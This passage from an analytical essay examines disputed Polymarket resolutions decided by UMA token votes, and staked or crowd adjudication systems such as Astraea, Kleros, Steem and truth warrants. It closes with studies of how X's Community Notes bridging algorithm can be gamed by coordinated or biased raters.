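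The large holder's 5 million tokens, a quarter of the votes, could not have decided the outcome alone. UMA still accepted a simple majority in March 2025, so with 20 million tokens voting, "yes" needed just over 10 million. Slightly more than 5 million of those had to come from other holders, or about a third of their 15 million. Under the 65% threshold that UMA adopted later, "yes" would have needed 13 million tokens, including 8 million from other holders, or more than half of theirs.

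The 5 million tokens could still have tipped a close vote. Whether they did depends on how lopsided the result was:

| Share of votes for "yes" | If the large holder had not voted | If the large holder had voted against "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 30% |
| 65% | 53% | 40% |
| 80% | 73% | 55% |
| 95% | 93% | 70% |

If "yes" received more than 62.5% of the vote, it would have won a simple majority without the large holder. Above 75%, it would have won even if the large holder had voted the other way. DL News checked 30 recent disputes in July 2025 and found that the winning answer had at least 95% of the vote in 26 of them. If the minerals vote was similarly lopsided, the large holder didn't change the outcome, and the main question is why nearly everybody else voted "yes" on an agreement that didn't exist.

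Lobbying may be part of the explanation. DL News saw chat logs in which a UMA token holder said that prominent bettors frequently asked for votes in line with their bets. It also saw a screenshot in which a holder admitted voting against their own view of a market. Neither document concerns the minerals bet, but both are consistent with pressure to join the expected majority. One trader said the trick is to push an argument just as people vote, because objections posted later don't count. Hart Lambur, UMA's chief executive, replied that his team was not aware of anyone approaching voters directly and that the rules encourage people to vote for what they believe.

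The sums involved don't fit the theory that someone bought voting tokens to win a bet. The most successful trader in the market made just over $55,000, and the biggest loser lost about $73,000. BornTooLate.eth's tokens would have cost more than $2 million, and the wallet's owner had started accumulating them over a year earlier. A 3% fall in the token's price would have cost the owner about $60,000, more than any trader won. But someone who already owned the tokens would not have needed to spend anything on an attack. An attacker could also have spread winnings over many accounts, which a list of the biggest winners would not reveal.

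The evidence about the person who proposed "yes" is better. A trader who calls himself 50-Pence admitted to DL News that he had made the proposal. A pseudonymous investigator, Mr Ozi, found that the wallet behind it had bet $200,000 on "yes" beforehand. If the wallet spent that much and nobody made more than about $55,000, it must have paid an average of at least 78 cents per contract. That would be quite unlike the textbook attack, which uses nearly worthless contracts, but the owner would still have stood to lose $200,000 if the market had resolved to "no".

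50-Pence denied cheating. He pointed out that the US Treasury Secretary had said on television, "we have a deal tomorrow", and argued that an announcement remains an announcement even if the deal falls apart. The rule partly supports him, since announcements counted, but it required the two countries to agree. One official's prediction about the next day doesn't show that they had.

The traders saw an attack, but a user on X cited in *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* blamed "extreme negligence" by both Polymarket and UMA. In this account, Polymarket published its clarification only after voters had committed their votes. A voter who then changed her mind could at most decline to reveal her vote. This timing explains why the clarification had no effect, but the voters had already misjudged the question with the rule and the news available to them.

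The verdict was therefore false, and a bettor with money on it started the process that led to it. The evidence that one large holder then controlled the vote is much weaker. A premature proposal, a vague clause about announcements, a Discord campaign and a late clarification could have produced the same result without anyone having that control.

### Zelenskyy's suit

The suit market depended on what counts as a suit. Ukraine's president had worn military-style clothes in public since the Russian invasion, and in late June 2025 he came to a NATO summit in a dark jacket with matching trousers. Some news reports called the outfit a suit and others didn't. UMA's voters resolved the market as "no".

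Vasileva reports in *The Polymarket community is raising awareness about an oracle attack* that traders suspected UMA holders of attacking a market with over $200 million at stake. DL News earlier described it as a $14 million dispute. If both figures refer to the same contract, more than 90% of the trading came after the dispute started, when Zelenskyy's clothes were no longer in doubt and people were really betting on how the vote would go.

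DL News' sources accused a group of wealthy bettors of seeking out questions like this one, where either answer is defensible. They said the group coordinated in a private Discord channel with about 50 members. DL News could not verify that or confirm that the group had any part in the suit verdict, but it found that prominent members' wallets had won thousands of dollars in disputed markets and rarely lost. Skilled readers of contract rules might have a similar record, and the members DL News spoke to said they only discuss trades in the channel and often disagree.

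Unclear wording makes a verdict cheaper to corrupt, because honest voters are already split and a briber needs to win over fewer of them. But bad wording is enough to explain this case without bribery. Honest voters could have reached the same verdict on their own, and the complaints came largely from people who had lost money.

### The UFO files

On 10 December 2025, a contract on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files that year settled as "yes", three weeks before its deadline. According to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote*, the rules required that a release follow from a White House order and that a consensus of credible reporting support the answer. An announcement not carried out in time did not count.

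CryptoSlate searched for such a release and found none. The National Archives had posted no new declassification notice. A Pentagon office had added images to its website that week, but they dated from 2022 and did not result from a White House order. The accompanying notes described the objects as unremarkable. Some of the entries were dated 9 December. If the vote followed UMA's usual timetable, voters would already have committed their choices by then.

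The article's headline blames whales, but the article gives no vote totals or holdings. Its main evidence is a burst of late buying, including an order of about $615,000 at 99.8 cents per contract. That order could earn only about $1,230, a weak motive for rigging a vote. It was placed around ten hours before settlement, when UMA's voters would normally have been revealing their choices on the public blockchain. The buyer may have read the votes as they came in and bought for a small, nearly safe profit.

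CryptoSlate suggests higher bonds and longer challenge periods for questions about government action. Neither would have helped much here, because traders disputed two proposals in time and the question reached token holders as intended. Its other suggestion, a list of the documents that count as evidence, would have addressed the problem by requiring voters to point to a White House order.

On this evidence the verdict was probably false, but why voters chose it is unknown. They may have treated the Pentagon's images as declassified files, followed one another, or protected their own bets. In both this case and the minerals case, the doubtful verdict was a "yes" before the deadline. Such a question can normally settle as "no" only after the period ends, but it can settle as "yes" as soon as enough voters accept that the event has happened, so anyone pushing a false "yes" can time the attempt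 for a weekend or a day when the news is confusing.

### Strategy's bitcoin sale

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is a company known for buying bitcoin and not selling it. Polymarket asked whether it would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June the company reported in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) gives an average price of $77,135, so the sale came to about $2.5 million.

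No one disputed that the sale took place within the period, only whether it counted if the public learned of it a day late. Traders challenged two proposals to settle the market as "no". While UMA's voters were considering the question, Polymarket published a bulletin stating that nothing had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe and that "confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify". Voters holding 98.6% of the voting power then backed "no". Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that some of them defended the decision on Discord by pointing to the date of the announcement.

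Two traders who had bet on "yes", William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket in New York on 3 July. They allege the company changed the terms after the event, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Their strongest point is that the original rules named information from Strategy as the primary source, and Strategy's filing put the sale in May. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* adds that they want the $1 payout on each contract, treble damages and an injunction. Polymarket had not responded publicly when these reports appeared.

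A practical argument for Polymarket's position is that a market has to close at some point, and a company might admit to a sale years later. But Strategy filed its notice before UMA had voted, so counting it would not have meant reopening a settled market. A rule requiring the event to happen by the deadline, but accepting evidence until settlement, would have dealt with both concerns.

Traders also compared the verdict with contracts on the same question that had deadlines of 30 June and 31 December, which settled as "yes" without a dispute. Both the sale and the filing came in time for those deadlines, so either reading gives "yes", and the comparison doesn't show that anyone applied the rules inconsistently.

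The price is more troubling for anyone who wants to use such a market to check facts. During the dispute, "yes" traded at about 12 cents, even though Strategy had already reported the sale. Traders were estimating how UMA's voters would decide. Anyone who read the price as the probability that Strategy had sold bitcoin in May would have been badly misled, although nobody had manipulated it.

The bulletin explains the 98.6% result better than vote buying, which is an unlikely cause. Polymarket issued the bulletin before the vote and nearly everyone followed it, whereas in the minerals market its clarification apparently came after voters had committed themselves, and they contradicted it. If Polymarket can settle a question by reinterpreting it, corrupting or pressuring the people who write its bulletins might be cheaper than buying tokens. Nobody has produced evidence that this happened in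 the Strategy case, and the lawsuit alleges breach of contract, not bribery.

### Peace with Iran

In June 2026 Polymarket had several contracts on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a permanent peace deal, each with its own deadline. Trading on whether and when they would sign totalled $345 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). The fiercest argument was over the contract that ended on 15 June.

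A qualifying agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or use equivalent language. Struct's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by June 7 2026*, which reproduces the rules of a contract with an earlier deadline, shows that explicitly temporary agreements did not count. For example, an extension of the ceasefire announced in April would not have qualified.

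The agreement declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations, which supported a "yes" verdict, but it also committed the two countries to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Opponents of a "yes" verdict added that the Strait of Hormuz was to reopen for only 60 days (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*). On 17 June, after the deadline, President Trump told reporters, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them". The remark suggests that he didn't regard the peace as permanent, though the rule concerned the agreement's wording, not his intentions.

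The second disagreement was about timing. On 14 June Trump wrote that the deal was complete, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalised a memorandum. According to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling*, the formal signing did not take place until 17 June. Ynetnews describes the rule as requiring either an official signing by the deadline or announcements by both governments that they had signed. Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?*, another version of the same report, gives the alternative to a signing as "unequivocal public confirmation by both governments". The statements of 14 and 15 June come closer to meeting Calcalist's version of the rule than Ynetnews'.

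UMA's voters chose "yes", and the market settled that way. By then, trading on the 15 June contract alone had reached $177 million. Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300, analysed the vote for Calcalist. He found that 565 people voted. The largest voter held 16.7% of the votes, the top five 41.7% and the top seven 50.3%, and all seven voted "yes". He also linked at least three wallets that voted "yes" to bets on the same answer.

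The voting figures don't support Ynetnews's conclusion that seven people effectively decided the bet. Those seven had 50.3% of the vote, short of UMA's 65% threshold, and the other voters agreed with them almost unanimously. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reported during the vote that more than 99% of the voting power had backed "yes". If the final share was similar, about 98% of the vote would still have been in favour without the seven.

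Near-unanimity doesn't prove accuracy either, because voters are under pressure to side with the expected winner. The three linked wallets reveal a conflict of interest, but Aganihu's figures don't show that they changed the result. Most of this dispute comes from the wording of the rules, which didn't specify whether a permanent ceasefire counted if a final agreement was still to come. Honest people could answer either way. The losers have a better argument on the 15 June contract than on those with later deadlines, which the signing on 17 June would have satisfied. Some of them have threatened to sue. Polymarket did not respond to Calcalist's request for comment.

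### From five disputes to a failure rate

The minerals case shows that UMA's safeguards can fail to prevent a false verdict. A trader noticed the premature answer, risked a bond to challenge it and got a vote, but the false answer still won. In all five disputes, somebody objected in time. Any errors came later, when voters interpreted a loose rule, read a bulletin or listened to people with bets. The losing side could then appeal only to a court.

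These cases can't show how often this happens. They became known because large sums were involved and the losers had an audience, whereas very few disputes reach the news. The Strategy and Iran markets are two from a year in which more than 1,150 bets had been disputed by mid-May. If they were the only mistakes, the error rate among disputes would be below 0.2%, but it could be many times higher if false verdicts in small markets go unreported.

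The selection can also make UMA look worse than it is. A correct verdict on a badly worded question will anger the losing side, so public anger is a poor measure of error. Among these five verdicts, the minerals verdict was false and the UFO verdict probably was. The Strategy verdict was false only if one rejects Polymarket's bulletin, and whether the other two were false depends on what "suit" and "permanent" mean.

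## Staked voting used to judge content and claims

Developers have also used staked voting to judge statements, articles and entries on lists. Usually nobody has bet on the answer, so there are no bettors with a financial reason to notice a false verdict. Several of these systems pick voters at random so that a large token holder can't use all her votes on the one question she cares about.

### Astraea's random questions

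In *Astraea*, Adler, Berryhill and colleagues (2018) propose a system in which people submit true-or-false statements and fund a reward for each one. A voter pays a small deposit before the system assigns her a statement at random. She votes in secret, and her vote counts in proportion to her deposit.

Other participants, called certifiers, choose which statements to judge but must risk a much larger deposit. If certifiers and voters reach the same answer, everyone who gave it earns a reward, and everyone who gave the opposite answer loses the deposit they placed on it. If the two groups disagree, the result is "unknown", and only the certifiers lose their deposits. A statement that no one certifies takes the voters' answer, but the voters earn nothing for it.

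Suppose there are 100 statements and each receives 20 equal votes. An attacker who could choose which statement to vote on would need 11 votes to control the result. If voters are instead assigned to statements at random, an attacker who casts 500 of the 2,000 votes gets only about five on any one statement. If honest voters are right 80% of the time, each vote on that statement has a 40% chance of being wrong, and a false answer wins about 13% of the time. The table gives the results that Adler and colleagues calculated for an attacker with a quarter of all votes.

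| Votes per statement | Accuracy of honest voters | False verdict on one chosen statement | False verdict on at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 12.75% | Nearly certain |
| 20 | 95% | 1.23% | 71% |
| 100 | 80% | 1.68% | 82% |
| 100 | 95% | Below 0.001% | 0.02% |

Random assignment thus protects a particular statement much better than the whole list. An attacker who wants to discredit the system may not care which false answer gets through. An attacker with a single target could vote honestly on the other 99 statements and earn the usual rewards there, so most of her 500 deposits would be at no more risk than an honest voter's.

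Certifiers can also block a true verdict. Whoever has the largest certifying deposit on a statement can turn a correct answer into "unknown" by certifying the opposite. That person loses the deposit, but a politician who only wants to keep a true accusation from being confirmed might be willing to lose it.

Adler and colleagues limit the rewards so that careless voting loses money. Suppose a statement carries a reward of 250 units and attracts 1,000 units of deposits, all on the same side. A voter who put in 10 units earns 2.5 when she is right and loses 10 when she is wrong, so she needs to be right 80% of the time to break even. Certifiers draw their rewards from separate funds for true and false statements, which is meant to discourage people from answering "true" every time. If most statements are true, the fund for true ones runs down, and certifiers earn more by looking for false ones.

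The analysis assumes that voters judge independently, and the paper includes no test with people. *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (2021) describes a related design, Shintaku, that pays voters only if a pair of questions turns out to have different answers. Voters who always answer "true" then earn nothing, but somebody has to find suitable pairs.

### Registries and random juries

A token-curated registry is a list whose entries token holders control. An applicant posts a deposit, and the entry joins the list unless a challenger matches the deposit within a set period. If someone does, token holders vote, and the loser's deposit goes partly to the winner and partly to the holders who voted with the majority. In theory, holders want an accurate list because a useful one attracts applicants, who have to buy tokens to apply. Civil, a journalism company, opened a registry of newsrooms in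 2019 and allowed appeals to a council. The company closed the following year.

A registry whose entries are put to a vote of all token holders has the same weakness as UMA, because a large holder can vote for her own entry. The deposit deters spam, but a place on a trusted list may be worth far more to a fraudster than the deposit.

Kleros, a blockchain-based court, runs registries in which a small jury decides challenges. Would-be jurors stake a token called PNK in a specialised court, and the system draws jurors with probability proportional to their stake (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021, *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*). It can draw the same person more than once, giving them more than one vote. A losing party can appeal to a jury twice as large plus one, so a case that starts with three jurors can go to seven, then 15, then 31.

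If an attacker holds a share p of the stake in a court, her chance of getting at least two of three votes is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With 30% of the stake, that is 0.189 + 0.027, or about 22%. The table extends the calculation to larger juries, assuming that draws are independent and that all other jurors vote for the truth.

| Attacker's share of the stake | 3 jurors | 7 jurors | 15 jurors | 31 jurors |
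|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 0.003% | Below 0.001% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 45% | 43% | 39% | 35% | 29% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% | 79% | 87% |

Appeals work well against an attacker who holds 30% of the stake and poorly against one who holds 45%. If the attacker holds 60%, appeals make the attacker more likely to win, because they enlarge the jury, and a larger jury matches the distribution of stake more closely.

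Honest jurors' mistakes also help the attacker. If the other jurors are wrong 20% of the time, an attacker with 30% of the stake gets a false verdict from a jury of three about 41% of the time and from a jury of 31 about 25% of the time. Without the attacker, 31 honest jurors would reach a false verdict only about 0.01% of the time.

Somebody also has to pay for the larger jury. At $10 per juror, an appeal to seven jurors costs $70 and one to 31 costs $310. Lesaege and colleagues describe one arrangement in which both sides must fund an appeal, and if only one side pays, it wins by default. An attacker who lost the first round could then appeal and win without another vote if the honest side didn't pay. Outsiders can prevent this by funding the honest side, and they collect part of the attacker's money if that side wins. But they must first notice the case and expect the honest side to win.

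Appeals also make bribery harder, because the final ruling decides which jurors Kleros pays. Buterin examined a similar defence. Suppose each of three jurors is due a $10 fee and risks a $30 deposit. If two take bribes and an appeal overturns their verdict, the third collects all three fees and both lost deposits, a total of $90.

An attacker might save money by choosing a small court. Kleros reports that its Curation Court, which judges list entries, holds 34% of the PNK staked on one of the blockchains Kleros uses, so a 30% share of that court is only about 10% of the PNK staked on that blockchain. Appeals can move cases to courts with more stake, but jurors there may know less about the subject. If an attacker controls even the highest court, the remaining defence is a fork that excludes the attacker's tokens, and in 2021 Kleros had no formal procedure for one.

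### Kleros in practice

Kleros first tested its registry in 2018 with a list of pictures of "doge", the dog from an internet joke. Kleros' *Doges on Trial* explains that users could submit pictures, challenge other people's, or serve as jurors. Some tried to get cats onto the list. CoinDesk (2018) reported that one user, Tristan Roberts, offered jurors 0.3 ether to accept a cat but gave up because the bribes would have cost more than the prize. At least one other user apparently got a cat accepted.

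Roberts's failure is weak evidence that Kleros can resist bribery, since he had only a small prize to win.

The trial also exposed a conflict of interest, because people who owned Kleros's token decided a dispute to which Kleros was a party. LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge* recounts how a user named Ricky got a cat onto the list and Kleros called the submission invalid. The dispute went to Kleros's own court, which ruled for Kleros, perhaps correctly.

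Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* reports that roughly 70% of all votes in the trial were for "not doge", so a lazy juror might profit by always giving that answer. Lesaege and colleagues provide a formula for the deposit needed to prevent this. If a careful juror agrees with the final ruling 95% of the time and a lazy one 70%, the lazy juror loses money only when the deposit is more than about 2.8 times the fee. A $10 fee would need a deposit above $28. But the formula assumes that all the other jurors do their work.

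A more serious dispute arose in 2022 over insurance sold by Unslashed. Kleros' *How the UST Depeg Opened a New Chapter in the History* explains that anyone could challenge an insurance claim, and Kleros jurors then decided whether to pay it. Avraham Eisenberg, in *The Kleros experiment has failed* on the newsletter deepfivalue, accused a Kleros co-founder of voting through linked accounts to reject claims against a pool in which those accounts had invested hundreds of ether. He alleged that these accounts cast more than 51% of the votes in several rounds of case 1170. Eisenberg was involved in that case and acknowledged his bias.

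P2P Foundation's *Kleros* quotes Buterin's comments on the affair. Buterin repeated another participant's accusation that a single developer had a 25% stake, but took no side in the case. He argued that nobody should hold that large a stake in a high-level court if people are to trust it.

The two accusations are hard to reconcile. Someone with 25% of the stake would win a majority about 16% of the time with three jurors, 7% with seven, and under 2% with 15. Winning majorities in several rounds would have been very unlikely unless the share was larger than 25% when the system drew the jurors.

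A thread on Kleros's forum, *Transparency report for $PNK*, relays a response from someone who said they had encouraged others to stake more because few holders had been staking and Eisenberg looked like a serious attacker. The thread's author found this reasonable but also saw considerable evidence that a team member had increased their own stake, and asked for a full account. Blockchain records don't show whether someone staked tokens to defend a court or to control it.

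Kleros has handled far more disputes than most rivals. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) reports that it had allegedly settled more than 1,000, while *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) puts the total for a similar service, Aragon Court, below 50. Kleros's own figures show more than 16,000 submissions to its lists and 508 disputes in the Curation Court, or about three disputes per 100 submissions. Of those disputes, 235 were in 2025. Many entries identify who is behind a blockchain address, which is usually easier to check than a claim in a news article.

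These totals don't measure how often the juries were right. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had measured Kleros's error rate, so the idea that jurors converge on the truth remained a conjecture. *Kleros*, a socio-legal case study, later reported a user survey and trials of the interface, but neither can measure how many verdicts were wrong. Kleros has also compared language models' decisions on its cases with its jurors' decisions, which measures agreement rather than accuracy.

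### Votes for sale on Steem

Steem, a social network launched in 2016, let token holders vote on posts. Each vote, weighted by the voter's stake, moved a post up the rankings and increased its share of newly issued tokens. Votes expressed approval rather than a judgement about truth, and voters lost no stake for promoting a bad post.

Many holders sold their votes. Automated accounts took payments from authors and voted for their posts, which could lift a post onto the page of popular articles. Authors recovered some, and sometimes all, of the cost in newly issued tokens. Other users helped pay for the promotion because the new tokens diluted their holdings.

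In February 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the blockchain Tron, bought Steemit, the company behind the main website of the Steem blockchain, along with a stake of roughly a fifth of all Steem tokens. Steem's elected operators froze the stake because they feared he would use it to take control. On 2 March, the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex staked tokens their customers had deposited and helped elect operators who supported Sun. Each account could vote with its full weight for up to 30 candidates for the 20 main positions, so the side with the most stake could fill them all. Binance and Huobi later withdrew their votes, and many users left for Hive, a copy of the Steem blockchain that excluded the disputed stake.

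The exchanges had voted with their customers' tokens, so the customers would have borne most of the loss from a fall in price. UMA's argument that voters will protect the value of their tokens is weaker whenever a custodian can vote with tokens that belong to other people. An attacker also doesn't need to buy tokens if she can persuade an exchange that already holds them to vote her way.

### Money behind an author's claim

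Some proposals require a stake from the author as well as the people who judge her work. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that authors back a factual claim with a bond and challengers post an equal one. A jury decides who is right, and the losing bond pays the winner, the jurors and the operator. Jurors must prove their identity, post a smaller bond and explain their votes in writing. Users not involved in the dispute rate these explanations, and a juror with poor ratings loses her bond.

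The draw favours people with good reputations rather than those with the most tokens. If 30% of the possible jurors are colluding, they get a majority on a 15-person jury 5.0% of the time and on a 31-person jury 0.94% of the time, much as in Kleros. But here a rich attacker has to recruit 30% of the possible jurors, so the protection depends on the identity checks.

The paper is exploratory, and its estimate of how many jurors are needed is far too low. Barbosa and colleagues assume that a network with 500 million posts a day would have 104,000 disputes an hour, and that each dispute would take 31 jurors one hour to decide. They calculate that 807,000 jurors working four hours a day would be enough, but they get this figure by dividing the work from one hour of disputes by the hours each juror works in a day. A full day would bring about 2.5 million disputes, which would take 77 million hours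 of work and more than 19 million jurors.

Requiring challengers to match an author's bond may also favour rich authors. Someone could put $1 million behind a false claim, and only a challenger with another $1 million could contest it. Barbosa and colleagues suggest showing content with larger bonds more prominently. This could let authors buy attention, but they point out that a liar can lose the bond. They also cite earlier evidence that bonds make content seem more credible. A false claim with a bond too large for anyone to match might therefore mislead more people than the same claim without a bond.

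Marshall Van Alstyne of Boston University has proposed a similar arrangement called truth warrants. An author can guarantee a claim with money, which a challenger collects if a jury finds the claim false. Readers can draw conclusions when an author refuses to offer a warrant.

The deterrent depends on how often someone challenges a lie. If a lie has a 20% chance of being challenged and the jury rules correctly 90% of the time, a liar with a $10,000 warrant expects to lose $1,800. A seller who could make $5,000 from a false health claim would still profit. The warrant would have to exceed $5,000 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9), or about $27,800, to deter her.

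*SOCIALTRUSTR* (Arto, Sciullo and colleagues, 2025) presents working software in which users buy a badge with tokens and stake tokens to publish or judge content, but it weights their votes by reputation and stated confidence. Reputation runs from 0 to 100, and new users start at 50. Voters on the losing side lose reputation and some or all of the tokens they staked on the vote.

To test the incentives, Arto and colleagues simulated ten users over 200 rounds. In each round, users voted at random, with a 70% chance of "true" and a 30% chance of "false". No user ended up with far more reputation than the others. But the simulation had no true or false content and no attacker, so it can't show whether the system reaches correct verdicts or resists manipulation.

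The published formulas suggest that a rich attacker could outvote honest users and gain influence by doing so. Suppose 100 honest users with reputations of 80 vote against her with full confidence. Their combined weight is 8,000, so she can outvote them with 161 new accounts, each with a reputation of 50. Each honest user's reputation would then fall to about 48, while the reputation of each of her accounts would rise to about 58. In the next vote, she would have nearly twice their combined weight.

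She could also recover most of her money, because the system keeps its token at a fixed price and buys tokens back from users who want to leave. This protects honest users from losses, but it also means a false verdict would not lower the value of her tokens, whereas UMA's design assumes it would.

### When nobody has bet on the answer

The rule that a false verdict must cost an attacker more than she gains is hard to apply to a news article, because the possible gain is harder to estimate than in a betting market, where open interest is a rough guide. A false verdict on a claim about a candidate might help decide an election, and volunteers could not plausibly stake as much as a government or a wealthy donor might pay for that.

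Staked voting also gives fewer people a reason to defend the truth than a betting market does. Suppose a false article costs each of a million readers one cent. The total harm is $10,000, but no reader would risk $100 to challenge the article. A reward from the author's bond helps only if the author has posted a bond, and an author who expects a challenge can choose not to.

Barbosa and colleagues point out that a claim may go unchallenged because it is obviously true, too trivial to bother with, or unknown to the people who could judge it. A system that labels every unchallenged claim "verified" would reward authors for being obscure.

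Many claims don't fit a choice between two answers. Kleros uses plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Suppose 15 jurors are judging a misleading article and an attacker controls six of them. If five of the honest jurors vote "false" and four vote "misleading", the attacker wins with "true". Options on a fact-checking site would often be as similar as "false" and "misleading". Lesaege and colleagues recognise this problem and discuss ranked voting as a remedy.

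Kleros, like UMA, rewards people for predicting one another's votes (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). On a political claim, the easiest opinion to predict may be the most common one among token holders, and a juror could follow it without any bribe.

Other claims have no answer yet. Adler and colleagues would let voters choose "unknown", but nobody earns a reward when that option wins, even a voter who worked hard to establish that the evidence is insufficient. Knowledge can also change after a verdict. Barbosa and colleagues give the example of dietary advice, which once warned against all fats and now recommends some of them. They would let a jury reconsider a claim when new evidence appears, but by then the system may have paid the bond to people who were right only by the standards of the time.

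## Crowd fact-checking without stakes: Community Notes

Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, covers far more claims than any of the staked systems, and its raters risk no money. Contributors write short notes to correct posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". By December 2025, about 1.3 million people had given 184 million ratings to more than 2.2 million notes (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*). Meta, TikTok and Google have introduced similar programmes.

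Joining Community Notes is free but takes time. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) lists the requirements as six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record. X then admits eligible people at intervals and at random, according to the explainer *Be Verified*. Newcomers have to rate other people's notes before they can write their own.

### The bridging algorithm

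X scores notes with a bridging algorithm, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, not the number of votes. It treats "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and tries to predict every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates all these numbers from past ratings alone, choosing values that keep prediction errors small, with a penalty for large values. Raters who often disagree end up at opposite ends of a single viewpoint scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation. X shows a note if its quality reaches about 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several other checks.

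The penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so when either could explain a note's support, the algorithm attributes most of that support to viewpoint. The table shows the effect for raters on two sides, A and B, with viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5. It sets the overall average and each rater's leniency at 0.17, as in the calculations in *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). It uses the current penalty strengths reported in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026).

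| "Helpful" from side A | "Helpful" from side B | "Not helpful" from side B | Note's quality | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

Ten supporters on each side are enough to get the note shown. If all the supporters are on one side, its quality cannot rise above about 0.29 however many there are, so even a thousand would not get it shown. If ten people on the other side object, the quality falls further, because a difference in viewpoint would explain the disagreement.

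The note in the first row has support from both sides but too few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on quality works as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero.

"Quality" here means agreement that raters' viewpoints cannot explain, which is not the same as truth. An accurate note will score low if one side refuses to accept it.

### Manufactured agreement

Because the algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, one person can make several accounts appear to disagree with one another, then have them vote together. This is a Sybil attack in which the accounts must also look different from one another. Selvam and colleagues, from Stanford and X, studied how far such accounts could distort the core algorithm. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, and a fifth interned there.

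They used X's public data from January 2025 to study notes less than two weeks old, since X fixes a note's status after that. For each note, they estimated how many extra ratings would lift its quality above 0.40. The table shows the share of notes that would need fewer than ten. For the middle column, they assumed that the attacker's accounts appear only about as far apart as the accounts in their simulation did. For the last column, they let the attacker's accounts cover the full range of real raters.

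| Notes with a quality score | Accounts as far apart as in the simulation | Accounts across the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% figure is therefore an upper estimate for notes in the lower half, and the worst-rated notes were safe from an attack of this size. A low score doesn't make a note false, and some of the notes just below 0.40 were probably accurate and only needed more ratings.

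Selvam and colleagues estimate that pushing one susceptible note over the threshold costs $30.50. This covers one month of phone service for ten accounts, at $3 each, and 50 cents' worth of time to submit ten ratings. It leaves out the work of building up a rating history. Keeping the ten lines for the six months before the accounts become eligible would still cost only $180.

A real attack would probably be harder than the study suggests, because the study leaves out X's other safeguards. X looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar ratings, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The study also assumes that nobody else rates the note during the attack. In practice, a note attracts more ratings once X shows it, and a bad one may disappear again. However, Selvam and colleagues approximated the number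 of ratings an attacker needs, so a more efficient attack might need fewer.

X has since added a defence based on the study. X also solicits ratings from contributors, and it now calculates a separate score for each note from those ratings alone. It doesn't show the note if that score differs too much from the ordinary one. An attacker can't choose which of her accounts X will ask. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, she would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the estimated cost from $30.50 to about $3,000. Astraea and Kleros use random selection for the same reason.

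### Voting accurate notes down

An attacker may prefer to hide a correction rather than promote a false one. Truong, Wu and colleagues studied this in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) by running X's published code on invented notes and raters. They knew how helpful each note really was, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes. Each simulation had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and the number of ratings per note and per rater followed the pattern on X.

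The algorithm made many mistakes even when everyone was honest. In the most favourable of these simulations, it failed to publish 30–40% of the helpful notes. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it failed to publish only 1.3% of them, so missing ratings probably cause many of these failures.

Truong and colleagues then added "bad raters", who rated poor notes honestly but tried to vote down helpful ones. When about 12% of raters consistently did this, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes. Blocking all of one side's helpful notes while leaving the other side's alone took a larger group, about 20% of raters. The share needed fell to as little as 5% when honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to side.

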